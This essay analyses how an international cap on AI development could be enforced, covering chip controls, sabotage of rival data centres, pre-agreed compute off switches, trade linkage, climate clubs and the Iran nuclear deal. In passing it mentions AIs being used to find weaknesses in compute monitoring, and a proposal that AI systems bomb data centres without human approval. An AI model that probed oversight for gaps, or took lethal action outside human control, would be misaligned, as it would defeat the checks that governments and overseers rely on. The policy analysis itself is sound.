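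Each restriction that the United States imposes as part of ordinary competition is one it can no longer threaten to impose after a breach. It is now trying to close the rental and smuggling routes, which the Institute for Progress forecasts would otherwise supply nearly 40% of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027. If the United States closed both completely, it could no longer threaten to do so in response to a breach.

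An exporting state could recover some of its leverage by relaxing its chip controls when an agreement began. MIRI's draft does this by making chip sales between members easy and banning sales to everyone else, so a state that joined would have a supply to lose. The drawback is that the state would have more chips if it later broke the agreement. The draft therefore keeps large clusters under inspection and lets the Executive Council limit how many chips the world produces.

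China would also need to believe that the controls would end if it complied, and American policy has not made that easy. The Trump administration allowed sales of some powerful chips to China in return for a share of the revenue, while it tightened other controls. In November the Commerce Department imposed its new rule, and Trump pressed Nvidia to bring back its former chief executive Jensen Huang, a prominent supporter of chip sales to China. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, said Beijing recognised that US agencies had "different practices". That explanation may have helped China stay calm, but it also suggests that Beijing does not treat each new control as a deliberate message from the whole US government.

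Controls also give the target a reason to make its own chips. The more chips B makes at home, the less it would lose in another embargo, and the weaker A's threat becomes. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from FDD, a Washington research institute that favours stronger controls, reports that the Chinese military runs a growing share of Huawei processors but still seeks Nvidia chips. China is therefore still in the process of replacing American chips. It wanted its own chip industry before the October 2022 controls, so they probably sped up the effort but did not start it.

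This leverage may fade slowly. If Huawei remains about four years behind Nvidia until 2030, as Somala and Bye expect, an embargo could still do considerable damage during a short agreement, but it would be a poor basis for a halt that lasts decades.

FDD instead blames poor enforcement for the chips that reached Chinese companies. After the Commerce Department stopped enforcing its framework in May 2025, it did not clarify for about a year whether sales to Chinese subsidiaries abroad still needed a licence, and orders from Southeast Asia surged. FDD argues that the Chinese military's continued search for Nvidia chips shows that China has few good alternatives. It wants the department to start revoking Chinese companies' access to American chips they obtained unlawfully.

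That proposal would address the biggest weakness of chip controls as a response to a breach, because it would apply to chips already running. It would work best in data centres outside China, whose owners depend on American suppliers. In China, the United States would need Beijing's cooperation or some way to disable the chips remotely.

FDD makes a good case that better enforcement would leave China with less compute. It is less clear that the prospect of losing chips would make Beijing accept a limit on its AI or keep to one. During four years of controls, the two governments have bargained over tariffs, minerals and soybeans, but the United States has not offered to lift its chip controls in return for a verified cap on training.

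## Disabling the rival's compute

Chip controls leave B's existing chips running, so B can finish an oversized model and keep using it. A could instead disable those chips by attacking B's data centres or using an off switch that B accepted when the agreement began. If this worked, B's programme would stop and A could stay under the cap. The target is AI, but the method is cross-domain, because A answers a training run with a cyberattack, a missile or a command that shuts down hardware.

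### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published a strategy for superintelligence with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expected any great power to threaten sabotage before a rival could build superintelligence. Since each side could sabotage the other's project, both would have a reason to hold back. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

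In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that A would make such a threat because B, if it alone had superintelligence, might develop weapons that overcame A's nuclear deterrent, and no promise of peaceful use would reassure A. They also think A could carry out the threat, because leading AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, and most AI companies have poor security. A project that stopped to fix these weaknesses would fall behind.

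Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, and would physically attack its rival's data centres only as a last resort. The early steps are meant to show the rival that the state objects and is willing to go further. To keep the standoff stable, both sides would explain these steps to each other in advance, build data centres far from cities and allow some verification. They would also avoid fortifying their projects so heavily that it looked like preparation for a breakout.

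Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. A acts because B's project threatens it, whether or not B has broken a promise, and B doesn't need to know who made the project fail. Under an AI development limit, anonymity would be a drawback, because if B didn't know that A had caused the failure, or why, it would have no reason to connect the failure with its breach.

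A RAND team led by Iskander Rehman raised another objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja discuss. B loses about as much if A sabotages its project as it would by giving the project up. Sabotage that only puts both states back under the cap therefore has the same weakness as forgiving a breach, because B risks almost nothing by breaching the cap. To deter B, A would have to destroy much more than the breach had produced.

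Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. B would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and might choose less dangerous methods. If B fortified the project anyway, A would learn what B intended. These benefits do more to slow or expose a breach than to deter one.

### Can A see what it has to stop?

A also has to know what B is doing. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, describes how the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and sabotage it. Or the United States might overlook a new model design until China had an unbeatable lead.

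Satellites can spot data centres but not better algorithms. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said DeepSeek-R1 had surprised them in January 2025. A would also have to watch many laboratories at once, and a breakthrough might come faster than its spies could report it. The spying itself causes trouble, because an agent who can measure B's progress can also steal it. Arnold worries most that if B thinks A suspects a breakthrough, B may expect an attack and strike first.

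Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would create these dangers, with or without MAIM. This defence is fair where no limit exists. But if A and B have agreed on a cap, A can also respond to a breach with sanctions or a matching step of its own, and a mistaken tariff does much less damage than a mistaken attack.

They also deny that deterrence needs a precise red line. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly where the line is. MAIM's red line is AI research that runs without human researchers. They say most projections put superintelligence months or years after that point, which would leave A time to intervene.

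A compute cap would answer part of Arnold's objection, since it would give A a specific limit and inspectors to verify it. It would help much less with forbidden research. The estimate of months or years is also less reassuring if hardware keeps accumulating during the agreement. This happens under Plan A, and Forethought expects a later race in that case to take days.

### An off switch agreed in advance

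Plan A handles the accumulated hardware through what its designers call mutually assured compute destruction. Each government accepts from the start that the other can destroy the compute it builds during the deal. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, describes two ways to arrange this and recommends using both.

The United States and China would each have two ways to disable the other's compute. Each country's new chips would need a regular code from the other country to keep working. In case someone finds a way around the codes, the United States would also build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal broke down, each country could seize the other's sites, and Kokotajlo expects that the staff would destroy the chips before the troops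 arrived. China could then disable American compute without firing missiles at data centres in Virginia, just outside Washington.

Both countries would also keep reserve stocks of chips that the other could not destroy, in proportion to what each had before the deal. Forethought gives the shares in 2040:

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute under Plan A | 35% | 20% | 45% |
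| Reserve stocks | 80% | 8% | 12% |

If the reserves held only as much compute as the world had in 2030, they would be about one ten-thousandth of the total in 2040. A race that began after the destruction would therefore be far slower than one that used all the new hardware.

The destruction would restore the old balance in hardware but not in knowledge. Plan A makes companies publish their research, so China would have caught up in algorithms, and a state planning a breach could copy its best model to a safe place first. Kokotajlo prefers to hold back algorithms and let compute grow, partly because nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Forethought leans towards freezing new hardware and letting software progress slowly, because there would then be much less to destroy. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative.

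This would be among the easiest cross-domain replies discussed so far for B to understand, because B would have agreed to it and helped build the switch, but its size is a problem. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A describes the destruction in detail but gives the two governments no procedure for settling a dispute before they reach that point. In the plan's scenario, they disagree in 2031 about a Chinese company's research, and the two presidents threaten each other until they reach a bargain. Kokotajlo would handle such cases with tariffs and ordinary diplomatic pressure.

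The codes might allow an intermediate response. If B used 10,000 chips for a forbidden run, A could stop sending codes to those chips for a few months. B might do the same to 10,000 of A's chips, but this would do little harm to either economy.

### Days to detect, days to destroy

To destroy all of B's compute, A has to act quickly. Forethought warns that if A needs several days to detect a breach, B may already have finished, or may have copied enough of its work elsewhere to start again with a lead.

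Plan A proposes publishing the activity logs of research data centres as the work happens, so that rival companies and governments can all watch. Kokotajlo contrasts this with monthly audits, which leave a company free to do as it likes between visits. The logs help only if they are accurate, and B could use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. Forethought therefore suggests that AIs everywhere should refuse to do this.

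A can't switch off chips that B never declared. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that the plan's designers expect to locate 98.5% of existing chips. They calculate that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion.

Even if the logs were honest, A would have to interpret them. Radar can show that missiles are on their way, but the warning signs of dangerous AI are less clear. *Is it Actually a Deal?* compares them to a panel of quarrelsome experts who conclude that missiles might have been launched. A clear numerical cap would reduce this problem, but Plan A relies more on regulators' judgement about which research is safe, and Kokotajlo worries most that they will approve something dangerous.

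The destruction could also be too slow. B might have secretly disabled the switch, and B could fly in troops to defend its sites in Mongolia or disrupt the forces sent to seize them. Forethought proposes keeping American forces out of Mongolia and the surrounding region. A third AI power would make enforcement harder. If Europe had some data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, the United States could not stop a European breach without China's help.

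### Would A destroy its own economy too?

Forethought is most concerned that A would be able to destroy B's compute but choose not to. The comparison with nuclear weapons, which inspired both MAIM and Plan A's version, helps explain why.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reduces the nuclear standoff to a formula. V is what a state would gain from a successful first strike, and π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before the enemy can respond. D is the damage if it fails, and I is the cost of attacking. A first strike is worthwhile only if

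V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If D is 100, I is 1 and π is 10%, V has to be more than 910. The threat of retaliation makes attacking a very bad choice, and both states can survive by waiting.

A state that falls behind in a race to AGI has to stop the leader before the leader builds AGI. If the leader keeps control of its AI, the paper assumes that it will dominate the follower, which will have no way to strike back. If the leader loses control, both states suffer.

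Under Plan A, the state that enforces the limit faces retaliation. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed American data centres, the United States would destroy Chinese ones in return. Fear of retaliation deters a first strike in a nuclear standoff, but here it could deter China from enforcing the limit and so protect the state that had cheated. The fear would matter less if China expected to lose its data centres anyway, and Forethought thinks a determined violator would prepare to destroy them.

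China has another reason to hesitate before breaching the limits. The destruction would reduce its compute from more than half of the United States' to a tenth. Punishing a Chinese breach would therefore improve the United States' relative position, which makes the threat more believable against China than against the United States, the current leader in AI.

Disabling a rival's compute also requires more destruction every year. Forethought points out that a violator with intact chip factories could quickly rebuild its data centres, and one with billions of robots could quickly rebuild the factories. A would have to destroy the data centres, factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy. Nvidia's successful lobbying against export controls gives some idea of the opposition a president would face.

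Gan's payoffs can be extended to estimate how high A would have to think the risk of catastrophe was before destruction became worthwhile. Suppose A loses 0.5 from the destruction, half the value of everything it has apart from control over AI. If both states then return to the cap, A gets 2.5 − 0.5 = 2.0, twice what it would get from an ordinary race. If they instead race with their reserve stocks, A gets only 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. If both sides keep their compute and A joins a faster race, it gets 3(1 − p) − 0.8, where p is the chance that the faster race ends in catastrophe. Destruction followed by a race is better than this only if p is above about 57%, compared with 40% for an ordinary race. If A keeps its compute and waits while B races, it gets (1 − q) − 0.2, where q is the risk from B's faster programme and 0.2 is what A loses by pausing. Destruction followed by a race is better than waiting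 only if q is above 30%.

A's willingness to destroy its rival's compute therefore depends heavily on what it expects to happen afterwards. The threat would be easier to believe if an agreement set out how both states would return to the cap after the destruction.

Kokotajlo regards the severe economic damage as deliberate. If destroying compute did little damage, governments would threaten it over tariffs, whereas with damage this severe they would do it only to prevent something worse. But Kokotajlo accepts that a government could call the other side's bluff. A new American president might announce that superintelligence was now safe to build, and other countries might be too unsure of the danger to wreck their own economies. Kokotajlo would still prefer that outcome to an unregulated race, since governments would have had years to study the risk. This is a reasonable answer about safety,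 but the limit would still have failed.

Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. This would remove the hesitation that makes the threat doubtful. But a false alarm could then destroy much of both economies before anyone had checked it. The arrangement would also conflict with the understanding between Trump and Xi that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI.

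### Agreed shutdown and unagreed attack

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that limited enforcement measures agreed in advance are unlikely to raise the risk of military conflict. Withholding codes fits this description best, because no soldier has to cross a border and B has already consented. The main dangers are the economic damage and the temptation to misuse the switch. If China came to depend less on AI chips than the United States did, it might gain by triggering the destruction even though nobody had broken the deal.

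Seizing data centres is riskier, because consent given in peacetime may be withdrawn in a crisis. B could defend its sites, and the fighting would take place in a third country. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations when they are sovereign states with their own interests. Kokotajlo replies that other countries could take their place and that many would welcome the influence. The host might also want a say in whether the destruction went ahead. Kokotajlo accepts that even this version could lead to a world war, though it should be less likely to do so than strikes on either rival's own territory.

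An attack without prior agreement is much more dangerous. It might begin with a cyberattack, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect AI projects to become harder to sabotage as their security improves and AIs fix flaws in their software. The attacker might then have only missiles left, and it could fire them at the wrong data centre. The rival might also never have understood that a training run would provoke an attack.

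In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over an activity that looks harmless, because both have nuclear weapons. Policymakers may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take that risk again if a rival's AIs were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. The threat of attack is therefore hardest to believe after a modest breach of a training cap, when there is still time to try other responses.

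A could carry out a successful attack and still keep to the cap, but the attack would probably damage the verification that the cap depends on. B would have good reason to hide its remaining data centres and expel the inspectors, because their reports could help A choose its next target.

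## Linking AI limits to trade and other agreements

A trade penalty gives B less reason to hide its data centres or expel inspectors than an attack would. A and B could agree on the penalty in advance by making their trade conditional on both keeping to the cap. This is issue linkage, in which a state that misbehaves on one issue loses cooperation on another. Linkage can sustain an agreement that would fail on its own, but it can also cause the failure of one that would otherwise have survived.

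### How one agreement can support another

In the simple yearly example, B gained 2 in the year it broke the cap and lost 2 in every later year. The same comparison works for any agreement. Let G be a state's one-time gain from cheating, L its loss in each later year, and δ, as before, the weight it gives next year's payoff. The state keeps to the agreement if

G ≤ L × δ/(1 − δ).

The right side is the value today of losing L every year from next year on. If δ is 0.6, the multiplier δ/(1 − δ) is 1.5. Suppose that B, with this δ, has a trade agreement with A as well as the AI cap, and that its payoffs are as follows:

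| | Gain from cheating | Loss in each later year | Value of the loss today | Does cooperation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI cap alone | 10 | 6 | 9 | No |
| Trade alone | 4 | 5 | 7.5 | Yes |
| Both, linked | 14 | 11 | 16.5 | Yes |

The threat behind the trade agreement is 3.5 stronger than it needs to be, while the threat behind the cap is 1 too weak. If breaking either agreement ends both, the surplus on trade covers the shortfall on AI. The cap alone would need a δ of at least 0.625, but the linked agreements need only 0.56.

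*Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) developed this logic for rival firms that compete in several markets. Firms that cannot quite keep prices high in one market may be able to do so by threatening a price war in all of them. Neubauer (1999) describes the firms as exporting "slack enforcement power" from one market to another.

Spagnolo (2001), in *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation*, applied the idea to two governments that face a repeated prisoner's dilemma on each of several issues. In most versions of the model, they do best with a single "grand international agreement" covering every issue. Rules that discourage retaliation across issues, as the WTO's do, only remove useful options. But Spagnolo assumes that both governments are fully informed and that linking issues has no drawbacks. Conconi (2018), in *Linking Trade Policy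 to Non-Trade Issues*, points out that each added issue makes bargaining slower and harder, which may explain why governments link issues fairly rarely.

The linked penalty of 16.5 includes the 9 that B loses because A starts racing too. If A stayed under the cap and only ended trade cooperation, B would lose 7.5 and gain 14. Even if B went back under the cap after a year, the trade penalty would deter it only if trade were worth about 9.3 a year to B, almost twice as much as in the example. In this example, linkage strengthens A's threat to resume racing but can't replace it. If the threat fails to deter B, A has to give up both agreements to carry it out.

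### When linkage adds nothing

Linking two equally fragile agreements does not deter cheating. If A and B linked the training cap to a limit on algorithms with the same payoffs, B would gain 20 by cheating on both and lose 18 from the punishment, so it would still cheat. Conconi calls this Bernheim and Whinston's irrelevance result. When the parties are alike and the issues are alike and separate, linkage increases the temptation and the punishment in the same proportion. For linkage to help, the second agreement has to be one that both states find easier to keep.

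A trade agreement may have no spare enforcement power to support AI limits, because negotiators may already have cut tariffs as far as the threat of retaliation allows. Limão (2002), in *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, modelled two countries that cooperate on tariffs and pollution and can choose how far to go on each. In the model, if the two issues are independent, linking them improves cooperation on one at the expense of the other.

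Suppose that B could gain 7.5 by breaking an ambitious trade agreement worth 5 a year. The agreement only just holds, so it has no spare deterrence to add to the cap. A more modest agreement might be worth 4 a year, and B might gain only 4 by breaking it. If that agreement were linked to the cap, B would gain 14 by breaking both and lose 15, so both would hold. The two states would have accepted higher tariffs to save the cap. That could well be worth it overall, but exporters would lose out, and Limão warns that the losers may block such a bargain.

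Linkage can create extra enforcement power when the issues interact. Spagnolo and Limão use different terms for the condition, but in both models the gain from cheating on two issues at once must be smaller than the sum of the gains from cheating on each alone. Limão finds that tariffs and pollution taxes can meet this condition if the pollution crosses borders, governments care enough about it, and industries that compete with imports are not too powerful.

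Trade in chips might meet this condition as well. A state that has just broken the cap needs chips, so it would gain little by restricting chip imports at the same time. Trade in soybeans has no such connection. Breaking the cap could also reduce what B would lose by breaking the trade agreement, because a much better AI model might make B less dependent on A's goods.

### How linkage can bring down both agreements

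A state that expects to lose everything for one breach has no reason to commit only one. In the example, B would raise its tariffs in the same year that it openly broke the cap. If it broke the cap secretly, it would probably leave its tariffs unchanged, because a sudden trade dispute would draw attention to it. B would gain 10 and hope that A did not notice. A would then have to discover at least 61% of such breaches for the loss of 16.5 to deter B.

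Spagnolo suggests a partial remedy: handing each issue to an independent national agency. If the agencies can't coordinate a breach, the government can no longer cheat on every issue at once, but it still faces punishment on all of them. Some central banks have this much independence, but a great power is unlikely to give it to the people who run its AI programme.

Linking also makes false alarms more damaging, because if A wrongly concludes that B has broken the cap, both states lose their trade agreement as well. This risk weakens deterrence, since a state that expects to lose cooperation anyway has less to lose by cheating. If f is the yearly chance that a false alarm ends both agreements, δ in the condition becomes δ(1 − f). With the payoffs above, the linked agreements fail once f exceeds about 7%. A separate trade agreement would have held, because a mistake about a training run would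 not have affected it.

Linkage is weaker still if trade relations are already poor. Suppose that high tariffs have reduced the value of the trade agreement to 3 a year, while B could still gain 4 by breaking it. The agreement just holds on its own, because B would lose 4.5 by breaking it. Linked to the cap, it fails, because B would gain 14 by breaking both and lose only 13.5. The United States and China may be close to this position after years of tariffs and export controls. They last extended their truce by only two months.

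A and B could make the link one-way, so that a breach of the cap ends trade cooperation but a trade dispute does not affect the cap. In the original example, this deters B as well as a full link does, because the two states would cooperate on trade even without the cap. But the cap still depends on trade cooperation. If a dispute over steel ended that cooperation, A would have none left to withdraw, and B would again compare a gain of 10 with a loss of 9. Outside disputes have damaged arms control before, as when Russia suspended New START in 2023 during its war in Ukraine.

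Experimental evidence is mixed on whether people behave as the theory predicts. In *Multigame Contact* (Laferrière, Montez and colleagues, 2024), each subject played two repeated prisoner's dilemmas, either with one partner or with two different ones. The chance of another round took the place of δ. Played separately, the harder game required a chance of at least 0.52 for cooperation and the easier game required 0.11, according to the paper's online appendix. With one partner for both games, 0.38 was enough. Some subjects played at 0.5, where linkage should have made cooperation in the harder game sustainable.

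Playing both games with one partner did not raise the overall rate of cooperation. In an earlier version of the paper, Montez, Laferrière and colleagues report that subjects did link the games. Linking them helped pairs cooperate in both but made them less likely to cooperate in only one. Similarly, if A and B link trade to AI limits and fail to agree on AI, they might lose a trade agreement that they could otherwise have kept.

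### The climate club

The economist Giovanni Maggi distinguishes three uses of linkage in a 2016 survey of research on the subject, which Conconi summarises. Governments can punish a violation of one agreement under another, as in the example of A and B. They can bargain over several issues at once, trading a concession on one for a concession on another. They can also use the benefits of one agreement to persuade states to join another.

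The best-known proposal of the last kind is the climate club, which Nordhaus (2015) describes in *Climate Clubs*. If a country pollutes too much, others could respond by polluting more, but the extra pollution would harm them too. Nordhaus writes that such punishments "punish the punishers", and the same problem affects AI limits. A tariff avoids this problem because the penalty comes from outside the climate agreement.

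Each club member would maintain a minimum carbon price, for example $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, and charge a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. A small tariff can benefit the country that imposes it by pushing down the prices that foreign sellers receive, so the members would want to carry out the penalty. In contrast, A would lose by restarting its AI programme if B were ready to return to the cap.

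Nordhaus tested 44 versions of the climate club in a model of 15 countries and regions, combining four carbon prices with tariffs from 0 to 10%. Without a tariff, none joined. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, a tariff of about 2% was enough to bring all of them in. At $50, a 5% tariff achieved more than 90% of the possible gains. At $100, the club mostly failed even with high tariffs.

For example, with a carbon price of $25 and no tariff, the United States is better off outside by $8.2 billion a year. A 4% tariff makes it better off inside by $44.1 billion a year. Joining lets it avoid $15.6 billion in trade losses, but the larger gain, $36.7 billion, comes from its own tariffs on the countries that remain outside.

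The failure at $100 happens because a higher carbon price makes membership much more expensive without raising what the tariff costs an outsider. An AI cap could have the same problem. B's gain from a breach might grow every year as AI improved, while its gains from trade with A stayed about the same, so a trade penalty that protected the cap in its first year might be too small by its fifth.

Nordhaus also considered a tariff based on the carbon emitted in making each imported product. This is closer to a matching reply, and a target would easily see the connection, but it does little to make countries join. It would miss most American emissions from coal-fired power, because the United States exports less than 1% of its electricity. A tariff on B's AI services would have the same weakness if B used its oversized model mainly at home. The general tariff is stronger because it covers trade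 unrelated to the offence, but this also makes it harder to recognise as a limited reply.

Nordhaus warns that a climate club could damage an open trading system that took decades to negotiate. He argues that countries should form one only if the climate benefits justify that risk.

### What happens when the target retaliates

The model assumes that countries outside the club do not respond to its tariffs with their own. Nordhaus proposes changing international trade law to forbid such retaliation. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, object that a promise not to retaliate isn't credible, since countries refrain from tariffs mainly because they expect retaliation.

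In a simpler model that allows retaliation, linkage either fails or becomes a coordination game, in which a country benefits from joining only if enough others join. A country that is unsure whether they will is safer staying out. To join, each country would have to believe that more than half of the others would take part.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with students in groups of five. The groups repeatedly chose between a game with guaranteed trade benefits and a linked game in which these benefits depended on contributing to a common good. In some groups, a single vote was enough to choose the linked game. In others, it took three or four votes, and everyone who had voted for linkage then had to contribute. Twenty groups played each version:

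| Benefits of trade | Votes needed for linkage | Groups that tried it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | One | 19 | 15 coordinated, 4 failed |
| High | Three | 19 | Almost all coordinated |
| Low | One | 20 | Fewer than half coordinated |
| Low | Four | 15 | They coordinated |

Requiring more votes made groups slower to try linkage but more successful when they did. If the same is true of governments, a link that the United States and China negotiate as part of the cap should work better than one that either country announces alone. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from small groups of students playing for a few euros.

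Trade penalties have supported at least one successful environmental agreement. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, banned trade in those chemicals between members and non-members. Barrett and Dannenberg cite evidence that early members' participation led others to join. The treaty restricted trade in the harmful chemicals themselves, and an AI agreement could similarly restrict trade in chips.

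### Two AI powers

Nordhaus's objection to punishing pollution with pollution is strongest for large groups, because the added pollution harms many countries that did nothing wrong. In an agreement between only two states, A can aim its response at B. Punishment in kind is therefore more practical for AI than for climate, although A still faces the dangers of its own programme if it restarts it.

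A tariff works less well between two states than when a club of states imposes it on outsiders. The club's members gain partly because outsiders do not retaliate, and China has shown that it can. In a two-country version of Barrett and Dannenberg's model, linking trade to the cap can help only if each country would lose more from a trade war than it could gain by breaking the cap.

A breach could also let B escape the penalty. A country that leaves a climate club still needs its export markets the next year, but a state with a decisive lead in AI might be able to dictate its own terms of trade. In the worked example, B loses 16.5 only if A can still make the punishment last. If B thinks there is more than about a 15% chance that its new model would stop A from doing so, the expected loss falls below 14 and the linked agreements fail. Nordhaus's model has no equivalent, because each extra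 ton of carbon does the same damage as the last. Nordhaus notes that a catastrophic threshold would raise a different set of problems.

A club might be more useful for dealing with states outside the agreement. Iverson (2024) extends Nordhaus's proposal by dividing countries into two tiers. Those in the second tier must set their carbon price at a fixed fraction of the first tier's average or face tariffs. In the paper's model, the United States and the European Union form a stable first tier, and the arrangement achieves about a third of the ideal reduction in emissions. First-tier countries set higher carbon prices than they otherwise would because doing so obliges the second tier to raise its prices too.

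The United States and China could likewise set other countries' training caps as a fraction of their own. Each would then have an additional reason to keep its cap low. But if one country answered the other's breach by raising its own cap, it would also loosen the limits on every other country. It could avoid this by imposing a trade penalty instead.

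## The Iran nuclear deal: sanctions as the agreed reply to a technical breach

The nuclear deal of July 2015 is the fullest test of a trade penalty for breaking a technical limit. Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme, and the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany agreed to lift sanctions, which could return if Iran broke the limits. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* contains the full text of the deal and sets out the procedure, known as snapback, for restoring UN sanctions.

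### Nuclear limits in exchange for sanctions relief

The main limits concerned enrichment, in which centrifuges raise the share of uranium-235, the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7%, fuel for power reactors usually 3% to 5%, and weapons about 90%. Iran agreed that for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of the product. For ten years it would use no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, would check these numbers. American officials calculated that the limits would keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for one bomb, compared with two or three months before the deal.

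In return, the UN, the EU and the United States lifted sanctions on Iranian oil, banking and shipping in January 2016, once the inspectors had confirmed Iran's first steps.

The six powers had little use for a reply in kind. Five of them already had nuclear weapons, and none had accepted a limit on its own enrichment under the deal. If France had enriched more uranium because Iran did, Iran would have lost nothing. Sanctions were a cross-domain reply, but Iran could easily see their connection to a breach, because it had accepted the limits in exchange for sanctions relief.

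Iran, by contrast, could do little to the American economy through sanctions of its own, so it would answer renewed sanctions with more enrichment. The deal records Iran's advance warning that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part".

### How snapback worked

A party that believed Iran was breaking the deal could go through these steps:

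1. It took the complaint to a Joint Commission of all the parties, which had 15 days to resolve it.
2. If that failed, the foreign ministers had another 15 days. A three-member advisory board could give a non-binding opinion in the same period.
3. The Joint Commission had up to five days to consider the board's opinion.
4. If the complaining state was still dissatisfied and considered the breach significant, it could stop performing some or all of its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or do both.
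5. The Council had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. Otherwise the earlier UN sanctions returned automatically.

The last step prevented Russia and China from vetoing the return of sanctions. New UN sanctions need at least nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member, so either country could have blocked them. Under snapback, the Council voted instead on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* explains that a permanent member still in the deal could veto that resolution and so bring the sanctions back. Russia and China could not avoid a vote either, because the Council's president had to propose the resolution if nobody else did.

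The procedure could take at most 65 days unless the parties agreed to extend it. That was fast enough while Iran was a year away from having enough material for a bomb.

Snapback was a very large penalty, however, because by default it restored all the earlier UN sanctions whatever the breach. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) warned that Iran's threat to stop carrying out the deal could discourage the other parties from enforcing some of the limits. A small problem arose twice in 2016, when Iran's stock of heavy water, which some reactors use, slightly exceeded 130 tonnes. The parties settled the matter by having Iran send the excess abroad. The other parties could also have withheld part of their sanctions relief, but the deal did not list which part would fit which breach.

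### From the American withdrawal to 60% enrichment

IAEA inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits. President Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States in May 2018, objecting that the limits were temporary and did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. By November the United States had restored all its sanctions. Foreign companies that traded with Iran also risked American penalties, so most large European companies left even though their governments still supported the deal.

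Iran stayed within the limits for another year. In May 2019 it gave the remaining parties 60 days to protect its oil sales and banking, and said it would go further if they failed. It presented each step as reversible if the sanctions relief returned.

| Date | Iran's step | What the deal allowed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeded the stockpile limit and enriched to about 4.5% | 300 kg, enriched to 3.67% |
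| September 2019 | Dropped the limits on centrifuge research | Tests of a few advanced machines |
| November 2019 | Resumed enrichment at Fordow, an underground site | No enrichment there for 15 years |
| January 2020 | Dropped the limit on the number of centrifuges | 5,060 |
| January 2021 | Enriched to 20% | 3.67% |
| February 2021 | Stopped the extra inspections under the deal | Inspections beyond Iran's other treaty duties |
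| April 2021 | Enriched to 60% | 3.67% |

The first steps were larger than the percentages suggest. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. Ignoring losses, centrifuges have to remove roughly 810 of the other atoms to reach 3.67%, another 180 to reach 60%, and only four more to reach 90%. Most of the work is therefore already done in a large stock at 3.67%, and almost all of it in a stock at 60%.

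Iran's later steps were a response to attacks as well as to the trade it lost under sanctions. Its parliament ordered enrichment to 20% after the killing of the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020. Iran announced 60% enrichment two days after an explosion at its Natanz plant, which it blamed on Israel. The combination of motives made it harder for the other parties to know what would persuade Iran to stop.

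The staged breaches brought Iran few concessions. The Europeans set up a channel for trade that avoided American sanctions, but it completed only one transaction, a shipment of medical goods. In 2019 France proposed a $15 billion credit line, which never materialised because it depended on American consent. The Biden administration began negotiating a return to the deal in 2021, but Biden had promised this during his campaign, so the talks are weak evidence that the breaches worked. The talks failed in 2022. Iran had wanted a guarantee that no later president would withdraw again, which Biden could not give.

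Meanwhile, the steps used up the time that the deal had created. In February 2023 a senior Pentagon official said Iran could produce enough fissile material for one bomb in about 12 days, which was shorter than even the final 30 days of the snapback process.

### The European trigger

The United States was the first to try snapback, in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. In a letter that the United Nations (2020) circulated, the United States argued that the resolution named it as a participant and gave it a fixed right to restore the sanctions. Most members of the Security Council disagreed, and the attempt failed.

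Britain, France and Germany started the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020 but did not take the case to the Security Council for more than five years. By then Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium was nearly 50 times the permitted size, according to IAEA findings cited in the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025). About 440 kg of it was enriched to 60%, enough for around ten weapons if enriched further.

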